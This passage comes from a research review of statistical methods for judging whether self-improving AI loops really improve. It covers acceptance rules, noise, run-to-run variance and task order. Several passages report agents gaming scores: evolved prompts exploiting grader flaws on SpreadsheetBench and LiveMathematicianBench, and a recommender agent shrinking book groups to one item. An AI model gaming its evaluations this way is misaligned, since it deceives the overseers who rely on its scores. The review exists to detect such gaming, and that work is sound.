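| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 25–26% |

None of the 13 models averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Yi and Gosai conclude that AI systems cannot yet improve themselves recursively.

The positive averages are good evidence that agents make improvements that carry over to unseen tests. They are much higher than the best average in *AgentSWE*'s optimisation tasks, where no builder closed more than 5% of the gap, although the tasks and most of the models were different. The shortfall from 100% is harder to interpret, because the best possible result is sometimes a theoretical limit that nobody can reach, and reviewers accepted only tasks that were still hard for leading models. The announcement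 gives no margins of error, so the order of the top two models is uncertain.

Hidden tests do not prevent evaluation shortcuts, so before the organisers accepted a task, they also had agents try to break its grader. The results omit the agents' validation scores, so readers can't tell how much the agents would have overstated their own progress.

### Measuring the winner again

Developers can check a result without a new benchmark by measuring the winning version again under new conditions. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for a book recommender at Amazon. Over about ten weeks, an agent rewrote the recommender's training program more than 60 times and kept versions that beat the previous best score by a set margin. The score was the share of cases in which the recommender's six suggestions included the customer's next purchase.

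The winning version scored 6.90% on its best date, against 3.79% for a system that engineers had tuned by hand for four weeks. Chandran and colleagues then tested it on purchases from 11 different dates, where it averaged 6.18% with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The average gain over the hand-tuned system was 2.39 points, so the 3.11-point gain on the best date was about 30% larger than the average.

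Most of the gain remained, and it was several times the variation between dates. However, the comparison uses a single figure for the hand-tuned system, and it would have been fairer to test both systems on all 11 dates. Better predictions of past purchases also may not increase sales. An online trial was under way when the paper appeared.

The team's second system sorts books into groups for browsing. Its score rewarded groups of similar books, and the agent raised the score by making the groups smaller. Many ended up with just one book, which is useless for browsing. Testing on new dates would not have exposed this problem. The team had to limit the agent's choices and add a measure of how usable the groups were.

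A second re-evaluation gave a more puzzling result. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compared CMA-ES with random search, without any language model. Each method tried 120 versions of a bonus reward meant to help a small learning program solve grid puzzles. Each version's score was the program's average success rate during training, on two puzzles with three random seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run). Metoyer then tested each method's top three rewards on ten new seeds per puzzle.

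| Method | Score during the search | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

CMA-ES led clearly during the search, but all three of its finalists fell behind on fresh seeds. Metoyer suggests this was the winner's curse. But the random-search finalists were also chosen as the best of 120 on three seeds per puzzle, so the winner's curse should have lowered their scores too, and all three scores rose.

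The competing explanation is that some seeds are harder than others. Finalists from the same method ran on the same fresh seeds, but the two methods used different sets. If CMA-ES drew a hard set and random search an easy one, that could explain why all three CMA-ES finalists' scores fell and all three random-search finalists' scores rose. The seeds used during the search could have had a similar effect, because all the rewards in one batch shared them.

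Metoyer later compared the winning reward from each method on 20 new seeds. The CMA-ES reward was not significantly better on either of the two original puzzles, but it was significantly better on a third puzzle that neither search had used. Running all six finalists on the same fresh seeds would show whether the CMA-ES finalists lost more of their advantage than the others.

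## Rules for deciding whether to keep a revision

Remeasuring the winner can correct the final result, but by then the loop has already built on every version it kept. Under greedy acceptance, some of those versions will be no better than the ones they replaced. If each version gets a single noisy run, a change that does nothing will score higher half the time. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) tested this on the training of a small model by renaming a variable, which can't affect the result. The check accepted the change 8 times in 20. At that rate, submitting it five times would give a 92% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

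A stricter rule makes fewer false acceptances but misses more real improvements. Zanolini and Le prove that a similar tradeoff exists in contests that pay for progress. If the scoring errors are independent and normal, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back also pays something, on average, for a change that does nothing. A loop with noisy scores has the same problem, so its rule has to balance the two kinds of wrong decisions.

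### Four alternatives to greedy acceptance

*McNemar's exact test* compares two versions on the same items, using only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, on a 16-item test, only the new version is right on 6 items and only the incumbent is right on 2, a measured gain of 25 points. If the versions were equally good, each of those 8 items would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of the new version winning at least 6 would be 37/256, or 14%. The loop keeps a new version only if this chance is at most a set level, usually 5%, so it rejects this one.

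*Select-then-confirm* splits the items in half. The loop picks the best of several candidates on one half and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Luck on the first half doesn't help on the second, so the winner's curse doesn't affect the second comparison. But both comparisons are noisier because they use fewer items, and a candidate that is no better than the incumbent can still win the second comparison nearly half the time.

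A *Bayesian gate* takes into account how well earlier proposals did. Suppose their true effects have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement error has standard deviation e. If a candidate's measured gain is m, the best estimate of its true gain is

μ + (m − μ) × s²/(s² + e²).

The loop keeps the candidate if this estimate is positive, which requires m > −μe²/s². Across three of Hu and Tang's pilot runs, later rewrites of an instruction lowered accuracy by an estimated 9.4 points on average (μ = −9.4), with s = 7.1 points. If e is 7.9 points, a plausible value for 16 items, a candidate needs a measured gain of about 12 points. The version Hu and Tang tested also allows for the error that candidates share when the loop compares them with the same incumbent.

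McNemar's test is valid only if the loop checks the result once. A loop that repeated the test after every item and stopped at the first p-value below 5% would accept useless changes more than 5% of the time. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) avoids this with a betting test. The loop starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. At each item where the versions differ, it bets half its wealth on the new version, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop keeps the new version as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first.

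| Item where the versions differ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | win | win | loss | win | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

Nine wins and one loss leave the wealth just below the threshold of 20, and a tenth win takes it above. If the versions are equally good, each bet is equally likely to multiply the wealth by 1.5 or by 0.5, so the expected wealth is 1 whenever the loop stops. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the expected wealth above 1. This limits false acceptances to 5%, however often the loop checks.

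The 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so 100 useless candidates could produce five false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang also point out that the guarantee assumes the candidate is chosen in advance and the test items are new. Picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the items in later rounds, invalidates the guarantee for both PACE and McNemar's test.

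The rules differ greatly in how much evidence they require. The table shows the smallest measured gain, in percentage points, that each rule can accept if the new version loses no items. The Bayesian row continues the example above, with e shrinking as the number of items grows.

| Rule | 16 items | 40 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian gate | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
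| Select-then-confirm | 12.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 31.3 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| PACE | 50.0 | 20.0 | 3.1 |

### PACE against greedy acceptance

Shawn tested PACE in loops that rewrite the instructions for small Qwen2.5 models, mainly on school mathematics problems. Every decision used the same 40 problems, and Shawn then checked the accepted changes on a separate set of 120. A change counted as a false acceptance if accuracy on those 120 did not rise.

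In one experiment, the models sampled their answers at random, so the same instruction could score differently each time. No large improvement was available. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model size | Changes per run, greedy | Judged false | Change in accuracy, greedy | Changes per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
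| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

Two other statistical rules also accepted fewer than one change per run. Greedy acceptance clearly kept many changes for no good reason, but the changes counted as "false" include harmless ones. The largest model accumulated 13 false changes per run without losing accuracy. Even the smallest model's loss of accuracy is uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.1 from three runs.

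With 40 problems, PACE accepts a revision only if the measured gain is at least 20 points. Almost no revision in this experiment could have met that threshold, so a rule that rejected every revision would have done about as well.

A second experiment tested whether PACE also keeps real improvements. Shawn added a harmful instruction to the starting prompt. Removing it raised the score by 57 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 74 for the 3-billion one. PACE accepted only that change in all five runs with each model. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 42% were false for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The smaller model gained 57 points under both rules. The larger one gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy runs varied so much (standard deviation 30 points) that the difference could be due to chance. PACE also needed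 about 18% fewer evaluations because it stops once the evidence is strong enough.

Gains of that size are very easy to detect. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while greedy acceptance gained all 18 even though it also accepted some harmful changes.

### No improvement over whole runs

Hu and Tang compared the rules by the accuracy of the final version. They chose the main comparisons in advance. Their loops also rewrote instructions, with four proposals in each of 20 rounds. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and school mathematics. The table shows the average percentage-point gain on 600 held-out items when the loop used 16 items to select revisions. Each figure comes from eight runs.

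| Task and model size | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, 1.5 billion | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| Question types, 7 billion | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| Bank messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |
| Changes accepted in all 32 runs | 69 | 3 | 31 | 50 |
| Of these, harmful | 19 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

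No rule beat greedy acceptance overall. The Bayesian gate finished 2.1 points lower on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2). McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs. None of them was harmful, but the rule missed most of the available gain on question types.

The Bayesian gate depends on a good estimate of how proposals usually turn out. On mathematics, where the estimate came from a single pilot run, the gate accepted 15 changes, nine of which were harmful. Hu and Tang also tried a gate that made this estimate during the run. In one early test, it estimated that proposals were reliably good and began accepting changes that had scored worse than the incumbent, so they required the measured gain to be positive.

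The main comparison did not include PACE, but a smaller, earlier one, with three runs per condition, included a similar betting test with variable stakes. With 16 items, this test never accepted a change. With 64 items on question types, it gained 16.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while greedy acceptance gained 17.8. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 5.9 and 15.4 points. On bank messages, the test again accepted no changes, which was better for the smaller model because greedy acceptance lost 3.6 points.

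### Why a better decision may not give a better run

The two studies differ in how much there was to gain. When no available change is useful, the best rule is to reject everything, and this was roughly the case in Shawn's experiment with sampled answers. On question types, greedy acceptance gained about 14 points despite some harmful changes, so rejecting nearly everything gave up far more than it saved. Counting false acceptances shows the benefit of a strict rule but not the gains it misses.

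Reusing test items also matters. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions from earlier runs with newly drawn items each time, the stricter rules did help. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while PACE raised it by 0.02, McNemar's test by 0.06 and the Bayesian gate by 0.28. Perfect choices would have raised it by 1.40. With 128 items the rules differed much less, with average gains of 0.50 points for greedy acceptance, 0.43 for PACE and 0.66 for the Bayesian gate.

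Greedy acceptance becomes stricter over a run that reuses the same items, even though the rule stays the same. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 50% happens to score 62.5% (10 of 16 items). A new version with a true accuracy of 60% will then often lose to it. The incumbent's lucky score acts as an extra threshold, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. This protects the loop from many bad changes but can also block good ones, so adding a strict test may reject too much.

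Lock-in could also explain why greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run in Shawn's experiment and only about two in Hu and Tang's. Hu and Tang's loops stored each instruction's score, so an incumbent that scored high by luck kept that score. When answers are random and the loop measures the incumbent again in every round, a lucky score doesn't last, and an equally good candidate keeps winning nearly half the time.

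One experiment by Hu and Tang fits this explanation. When they drew new items in every round, greedy acceptance made 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. However, the loops with new items also had fewer usable proposals per round, so lock-in may not account for the whole difference.

A larger test set can reduce both kinds of error. With greedy acceptance on question types, going from 16 to 256 items raised the gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. None of the stricter rules helped as much, though the larger set needs 16 times as many evaluations. The larger set made no clear difference on mathematics.

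### Re-running small gains in training loss

When the score is the loss of a trained model, there may be no separate items to count as wins and losses. The noise comes from the random seed, and the usual remedy is to train again with a new one. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, built this into a team of research agents. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same code, the team follows three steps:

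1. If the new version beats the incumbent by more than 2σ, keep it.
2. If it wins by 2σ or less, train it again with a second seed and keep it only if both runs beat the incumbent.
3. If it doesn't win, reject it.

The chance of accepting a change follows from the normal distribution. The next table assumes that the incumbent's recorded score equals its true average.

| True gain | Greedy acceptance | With the re-run rule |
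|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 26% |
| 1σ | 84% | 73% |
| 2σ | 98% | 97% |

The rule halves false acceptances and rarely misses a large gain, but it does miss some small ones. It is much more lenient than a test at the 5% significance level. If the current version's score also comes from a single noisy run, the chance of accepting a useless change rises from 26% to 34%.

The team estimates σ from the re-runs, using the difference between the two scores in each pair. It starts using the estimate after three pairs and stops updating it after five. With so few pairs, the estimate will typically be off by 30% to 40%, and so will the 2σ limit.

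Gao and colleagues separately measured seed noise on the task from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's program in which an AI agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. Each experiment is a five-minute training run scored in bits per byte. They reran five configurations with new seeds and estimated σ at about 0.0007, so any gain of up to about 0.0015 needs a second run.

Noise in the score is large compared with typical late improvements. In one search, the team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730, an average of 0.0007 per change, or about one standard deviation of the noise. One of the seven only corrected the starting score for noise. The total drop of 0.0047 is still too large to be luck, because noise alone would put the best of 93 equally good versions only about 0.0017 below their average.

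Developers can also leave the search lenient and apply a strict test once at the end. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, did this for an agent that trains spacecraft controllers. The agent searches using single noisy runs. Afterwards, an audit measures the seed noise, retrains the best version with new seeds, and checks that it beats the baseline by a set margin. It also undoes the agent's edits one at a time, which can expose a useless change accepted along with useful ones. On both of the paper's problems, a rendezvous and a docking manoeuvre, the final controller's gain was many standard deviations above the noise.

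### Requiring two successes

Requiring a revision to win twice is a simple guard against luck. Suppose a revision that is no better than the incumbent wins a task 20% of the time, loses 20% of the time and otherwise ties. A rule that accepts any revision ahead in total after two tasks would accept this one with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2² = 28%. Requiring it to win both tasks cuts that to 0.2² = 4%.

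The same rule rejects many real improvements. Suppose a better version wins 50% of tasks, ties 40% and loses 10%. The loop would reject it 35% of the time if the version only had to be ahead after two tasks, but 75% of the time if it had to win both.

In *ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), agents solve scientific problems and turn repairs that worked into reusable instructions and code. The system keeps an update only if it reproduces the repair on the original task from a clean start and the updated system solves a larger share of separate validation tasks. The second check accepts any increase in the score, with no margin for noise.

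Over seven rounds, the system kept 70 of 161 proposed updates. The paper reports an erroneous-promotion rate of 1.23%, compared with 3.80% to 7.25% for the competing systems. That rate does not measure how many of the 91 rejected updates would have helped.

Here the checks did seem to improve the final result. Without the replay of the original task, the system achieved only 55% of its full gain over the starting version, and without the separate validation tasks, 59%. This differs from the result for instruction rewriting, perhaps because replaying a task can reveal that a repair never worked, while McNemar's test and PACE only require more evidence from the same kind of score. But the comparison uses single runs, so some of the difference could be run-to-run variance.

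## Repeating whole runs

Two runs of the same loop can end with versions of different quality, even with the same starting version and data. Language models usually sample their words at random, and a small difference in an early round affects every later one. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how good a method is in general.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured how much runs differ for seven methods that revise something around a language model while leaving its weights fixed. GEPA revises a prompt, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill revise *skills* (written instructions for a kind of task), and ReasoningBank collects lessons from earlier tasks. HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE revise the *harness*, the prompts, tools and code through which the model works.

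The researchers used six models, though they ran the more expensive combinations on only some of them. Their four main benchmarks were ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). They ran each method at least eight times per model and benchmark, and scored each final version 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks. This took 1,030 runs and more than 2.1 million test attempts in total.

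### Evaluation noise and run-to-run variance

If a researcher runs a method once and scores the result once, the variance of that score has two parts:

variance of the score = σ² + τ²

Here σ² is the evaluation noise, which is how much the score varies when the same version is scored again. The run-to-run variance τ² is how much the true quality of the final version varies between runs. Zeng and colleagues estimated σ² from repeated scores of the same version. To estimate τ², they took the variance of the versions' average scores and subtracted σ²/M, the noise that remains after averaging M scores.

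Measuring both versions more times will settle whether one particular version beats the version the loop started from, because only σ² affects that comparison. Comparing one method with another also depends on τ², because every run produces a new version. Two of GEPA's results show how much τ² can matter.

| GEPA on | σ | τ | Standard deviation, one run scored once | Standard deviation, one run scored 16 times |
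|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| ALFWorld, with GPT-5.4 nano | 2.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

Scoring the final version 16 times removes more than half of the uncertainty on Terminal-Bench but barely reduces it on ALFWorld, where the only remedy is to run GEPA again.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference of Δ between two methods is

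N ≥ 2((z₁ + z₂)/Δ)²(τ² + σ²).

Using z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The factor of 2 accounts for variation in both methods' scores.

On Terminal-Bench, the score from one run, scored once, typically has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. To detect a difference of 3.4 points between two methods, a researcher needs 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1² = 22.8 runs of each method, which rounds up to 23. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many runs.

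The 3.4-point figure is the median lead of a paper's new method over its strongest competitor, in a survey of 171 results from nine papers on methods of this kind. The middle half of the leads ran from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one run.

| Benchmark | Runs for 1.2 points | Runs for 3.4 points | Runs for 6.6 points | Runs for 3.4 points, each scored many times |
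|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

Consistent wins on many benchmarks can still show that a method is better, even if none of the wins would be convincing alone. But on most of these benchmarks, a single 3-point lead from one run of each method is almost no evidence of improvement.

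Zeng and colleagues also calculated how often running each of the four text-based methods once would identify the best method. It would do so 73% of the time on ALFWorld, 67% on SpreadsheetBench, 51% on OfficeQA and 33% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for guessing. A wrong choice on Terminal-Bench may make little difference, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GEPA averaged 73.5%, Trace2Skill 72.7%, ReasoningBank 71.9% and the unrevised agent 72.4%.

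A few extra runs can expose a lucky result. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of agents that detect faked medical images, the best run scored 87.0. Two more runs of the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5. The three runs averaged 79.3, no better than the average for an agent that did no learning. Another configuration scored 86.5 and 81.5, on average 4.5 points above that agent. *MedForge-RSI* calls this a genuine improvement, but two runs that differ by 5 points can't establish a 4.5-point gain.

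### Whether the loops had better versions to choose from

Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that these loops stall because the scores are too noisy to identify the good revisions, not because the model fails to write any. To check that good revisions exist, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills based on attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They then tested every skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks.

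Picking the best of 100 skills for each task would raise the estimated success rate to 61.8%, from 49.2% with one random skill. But the winner's curse would raise the estimate even if all the skills were equally good, so the researchers ran the same calculation on simulated sets of 100 equally good skills. This *equal-quality null* reached 58.4%. About 9 of the 12.6 points would therefore appear without any real difference between the skills, and the remaining 3.4 points are the evidence for real differences.

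The size of that gap depends on a setting that limits the assumed similarity between skills. Other settings gave gaps from 2.2 points, where the margins of error overlapped, to 6.4 points.

One skill also did well across all ten tasks, with a success rate of 57.5%, 8.3 points above average. This lead could be noise, because with 160 attempts per skill, the best of 100 equally good skills could be expected to score up to about 10 points above average.

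*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) provides some independent support from data-science coding tasks. When the researchers tested every candidate on fresh tasks, three times per task, a substantial share met their target for improvement, although the original validation had accepted only two. Some of the others may have met the target by luck, but further runs of the most promising rejected candidates provided evidence of a real improvement.

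### Choosing between them

Zeng and colleagues next tested whether common selection rules could find the better skills. They used another 100 skills on 11 tasks. The rules relied on only one or two attempts with each skill on a task, and the researchers estimated the skill's true quality from the remaining attempts.

| Selection rule | How often it chose the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% |
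| SkillOpt-Lite's or GEPA's own rule, two attempts | 48.6% |
| Language-model judges reading one attempt | 45.4% to 49.0% |
| Coin flip | 50% |

No rule did better than chance, but this test was harder than the choice a loop normally has to make. A single attempt either passes or fails, so many comparisons are ties. Even if one skill succeeds 55% of the time and the other 45%, a rule based on one attempt with each will choose the better skill only 55% of the time. Loops usually add up results over many tasks, so each choice is based on more evidence.

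Complete runs give more convincing evidence. Zeng and colleagues took eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, with two models, on 18 Terminal-Bench validation tasks. The loops had tried each version once per task, and the researchers retried each one about eight times per task. The loops' own scores showed improvements of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the new measurements showed changes of between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Overfitting can't explain the difference because the tasks were the same, so nearly all of the recorded improvement was luck.

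The runs all started from the same version, but by the final round the standard deviation of their true quality was between 2 and 5 points.

If noise holds these loops back, reducing it should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this with SkillOpt-Lite by averaging 16 validation attempts per task instead of using one. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, a version that scored well by luck often blocked later improvements, which is the lock-in that Hu and Tang describe. The result supports the hypothesis, but 3 points is a modest gain for 16 times as much validation. It would be useful to compare this with using the same computation for more ordinary runs and then carefully measuring their final versions.

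### Large gains that one sentence can reproduce

Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, using published prompts and skills as well as versions from their own runs. For each gain, they looked for the single instruction most likely to explain it and added only that instruction to the starting prompt or skill. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the added instruction, usually one sentence, recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

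Many of these instructions exploited a flaw in the grading or the test. When the researchers fixed the flaws and rescored the same versions, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows five benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Before and after evolution | Starting version plus one sentence | Before and after evolution, flaw repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas count as empty cells | 35.3 → 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 → 75.3 |
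| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Only a bare whole number counts | 11.5 → 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3 → 82.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One option is always right when offered | 37.0 → 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 → 59.6 |
| OfficeQA | Missing instruction about answer format | 35.5 → 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0 → 60.9 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | Correct answers in other words fail | 51.2 → 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.8 → 89.2 |

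For SpreadsheetBench, the sentence was an instruction to write computed values instead of formulas. For LiveMathematicianBench, it was an instruction to choose the option stating that a stronger result could be proved. That option appears in 85 of the benchmark's 177 questions and is always correct. The sentence recovered little of the gain on LiveMathematicianBench because the model often didn't follow it. The model followed the instruction much more often with the evolved skill, which repeated it and included a reason for it.

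A gain that one sentence can reproduce can still be real. On PUPA, which tests whether a model protects private information, Luna's score rose from 85.7 to 97.3 when a single added sentence told it not to copy personal details into outside requests. That was slightly more than the gain from the full evolved prompt, and the researchers found no flaw in the grading. The loop had found a real improvement, although a person could have written the instruction in a minute. The repaired grader is therefore a better test of whether a gain is real than whether one sentence can reproduce it.

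Several gains passed that test or came from benchmarks with no known flaw. On HotpotQA, 5.5 to 7.6 points of the gain remained after the grader was repaired. When the researchers ran GEPA again with the repaired grader, scores rose by 3.5 to 8.9 points, and the share of needed articles that the agents found rose by about 10 points. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, better search strategies produced gains of 8 to 13 points.

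The largest surviving gains came from Meta-Harness and AHE on ALFWorld, where two of the three models improved by 16 to 32 points. The starting agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and a run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. A change that helps on almost every task is easy to detect even with noisy scores, so this result also fits Zeng and colleagues' hypothesis.

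### Changing the order of the tasks

ReasoningBank and similar methods learn while the agent works through a list of tasks, so their results can also depend on the order of the list. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ReasoningBank and a related method, Agent Workflow Memory, on web-browsing tasks, running each experiment three times with GPT-5 mini.

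Scores varied more between runs with ReasoningBank than without memory in 10 of 12 task groups. By chance, this would happen in 10 or more groups about 2% of the time. With Agent Workflow Memory, scores varied more in 7 of the 12 groups, which is weaker evidence. On tasks involving the software site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

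Memory also didn't clearly improve the average score. On WebArena, the second-largest of the three benchmarks, ReasoningBank's score was 56.3%, compared with 54.8% without memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

That result used the usual task order, which starts with easy tasks. An agent without memory succeeds on about 75% of the early WebArena tasks but fewer than 40% of those after the first 150. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, agents with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower on average than agents without memory. In one shuffled order, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and Agent Workflow Memory 49.1%.

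The agent's memories may explain why. The agent could only use a browser, but it often wrote notes recommending APIs that it couldn't access. When a map site failed to load, it sometimes estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally produced the right answer, so the agent saved the method and used it again. The earlier it saved this note, the more often it relied on the method.

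Ye and colleagues then gave the memory-writing model the grading criteria, error messages from the websites, and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. This raised the score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the score without memory. Across the shuffled orders, these changes recovered 31% of the loss.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that task order can change which method ranks first. The study presented the same five learning episodes in three orders and kept the random seeds and other settings fixed. SkillOpt won with the original order, SkillBoost with the reverse order and Consolidated Memory with the third. If the methods were equally good, three different winners would occur by chance 22% of the time. The ranking is clearly unreliable, but only repeated runs of each order would show how much of the change came from the order.

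### Measuring a model that has not changed

Repeated measurements are also necessary when a loop trains the model itself. Researchers often count the problems that a model learns or forgets, but random variation makes both counts positive even for an untrained model. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same evaluations on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B and on copies trained for three rounds. The untrained copy's result is a *measured null*, the value a statistic takes when nothing has changed.

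In one test, the model answered 200 mathematics problems once each and always chose the most probable next word. Between two evaluations, the untrained copy appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Its answers varied partly because the server processed several requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. Xu and colleagues found that processing requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. With 128 sampled answers per problem, the untrained copy appeared to learn no problems and forget one.

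Another common statistic for identifying new abilities counts the problems that the model never solved in 128 tries before training but solved at least once in 128 tries afterwards. The untrained copy passed this test on 7 of 25 competition problems. To see how, suppose it solves a problem once in 185 tries on average. It then has about a 50% chance of failing all 128 tries in the first evaluation and a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in the second.

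Requiring two correct answers instead of one reduced the false gains from seven to zero in a single null comparison. Every training experiment had started by evaluating the untrained model, so Xu and colleagues had eleven such evaluations and could compare them in 110 ordered pairs. The average rate of false gains across those pairs was 5.8%. A null comparison is itself a noisy measurement, so one was not enough to establish that the stricter requirement eliminated false gains.

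To solve this, they combined all eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and tested each problem separately while correcting for the number of tests. This method produced no false gains on held-out evaluations of the untrained model.

Some gains held up when runs were repeated. Xu and colleagues looked at 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 tries. Training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of them, while three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved.

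Self-training also caused real losses. On a set of 1,163 problems, the trained models failed 88 to 106 that the original could solve, compared with 8 for the untrained copy. The problems were deliberately borderline, so the rate would be lower on an ordinary test. With one self-training method, the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 between runs with different random seeds.

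### Evolving a harness or trying again

A method with reproducible gains can still be a poor use of computation. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared harness revision with simpler ways of using five attempts per task. They used three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged two runs of each. Without test results, the score counts one final answer per task, while with them, a task counts as solved if any attempt passes.

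| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness, revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Revising one harness for all the tasks did worse than either simpler method in both conditions. But a better harness could also help with later tasks, which this comparison didn't measure. Wang and colleagues therefore evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the other 34. Both the original and the evolved harness averaged 63.2%.

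This result rules out a large improvement, but a true gain of 5 points could easily go undetected. Zeng and colleagues' measurements imply evaluation noise of about 5 points for a single score on 34 Terminal-Bench tasks. After averaging over three models and two runs, the difference between two harnesses would still have a standard error of nearly 3 points, before counting run-to-run variance.

Harness revision worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. Wang and colleagues compared agents that could revise their harness during a game with agents that could only refine their play, and gave both the same number of actions. The average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

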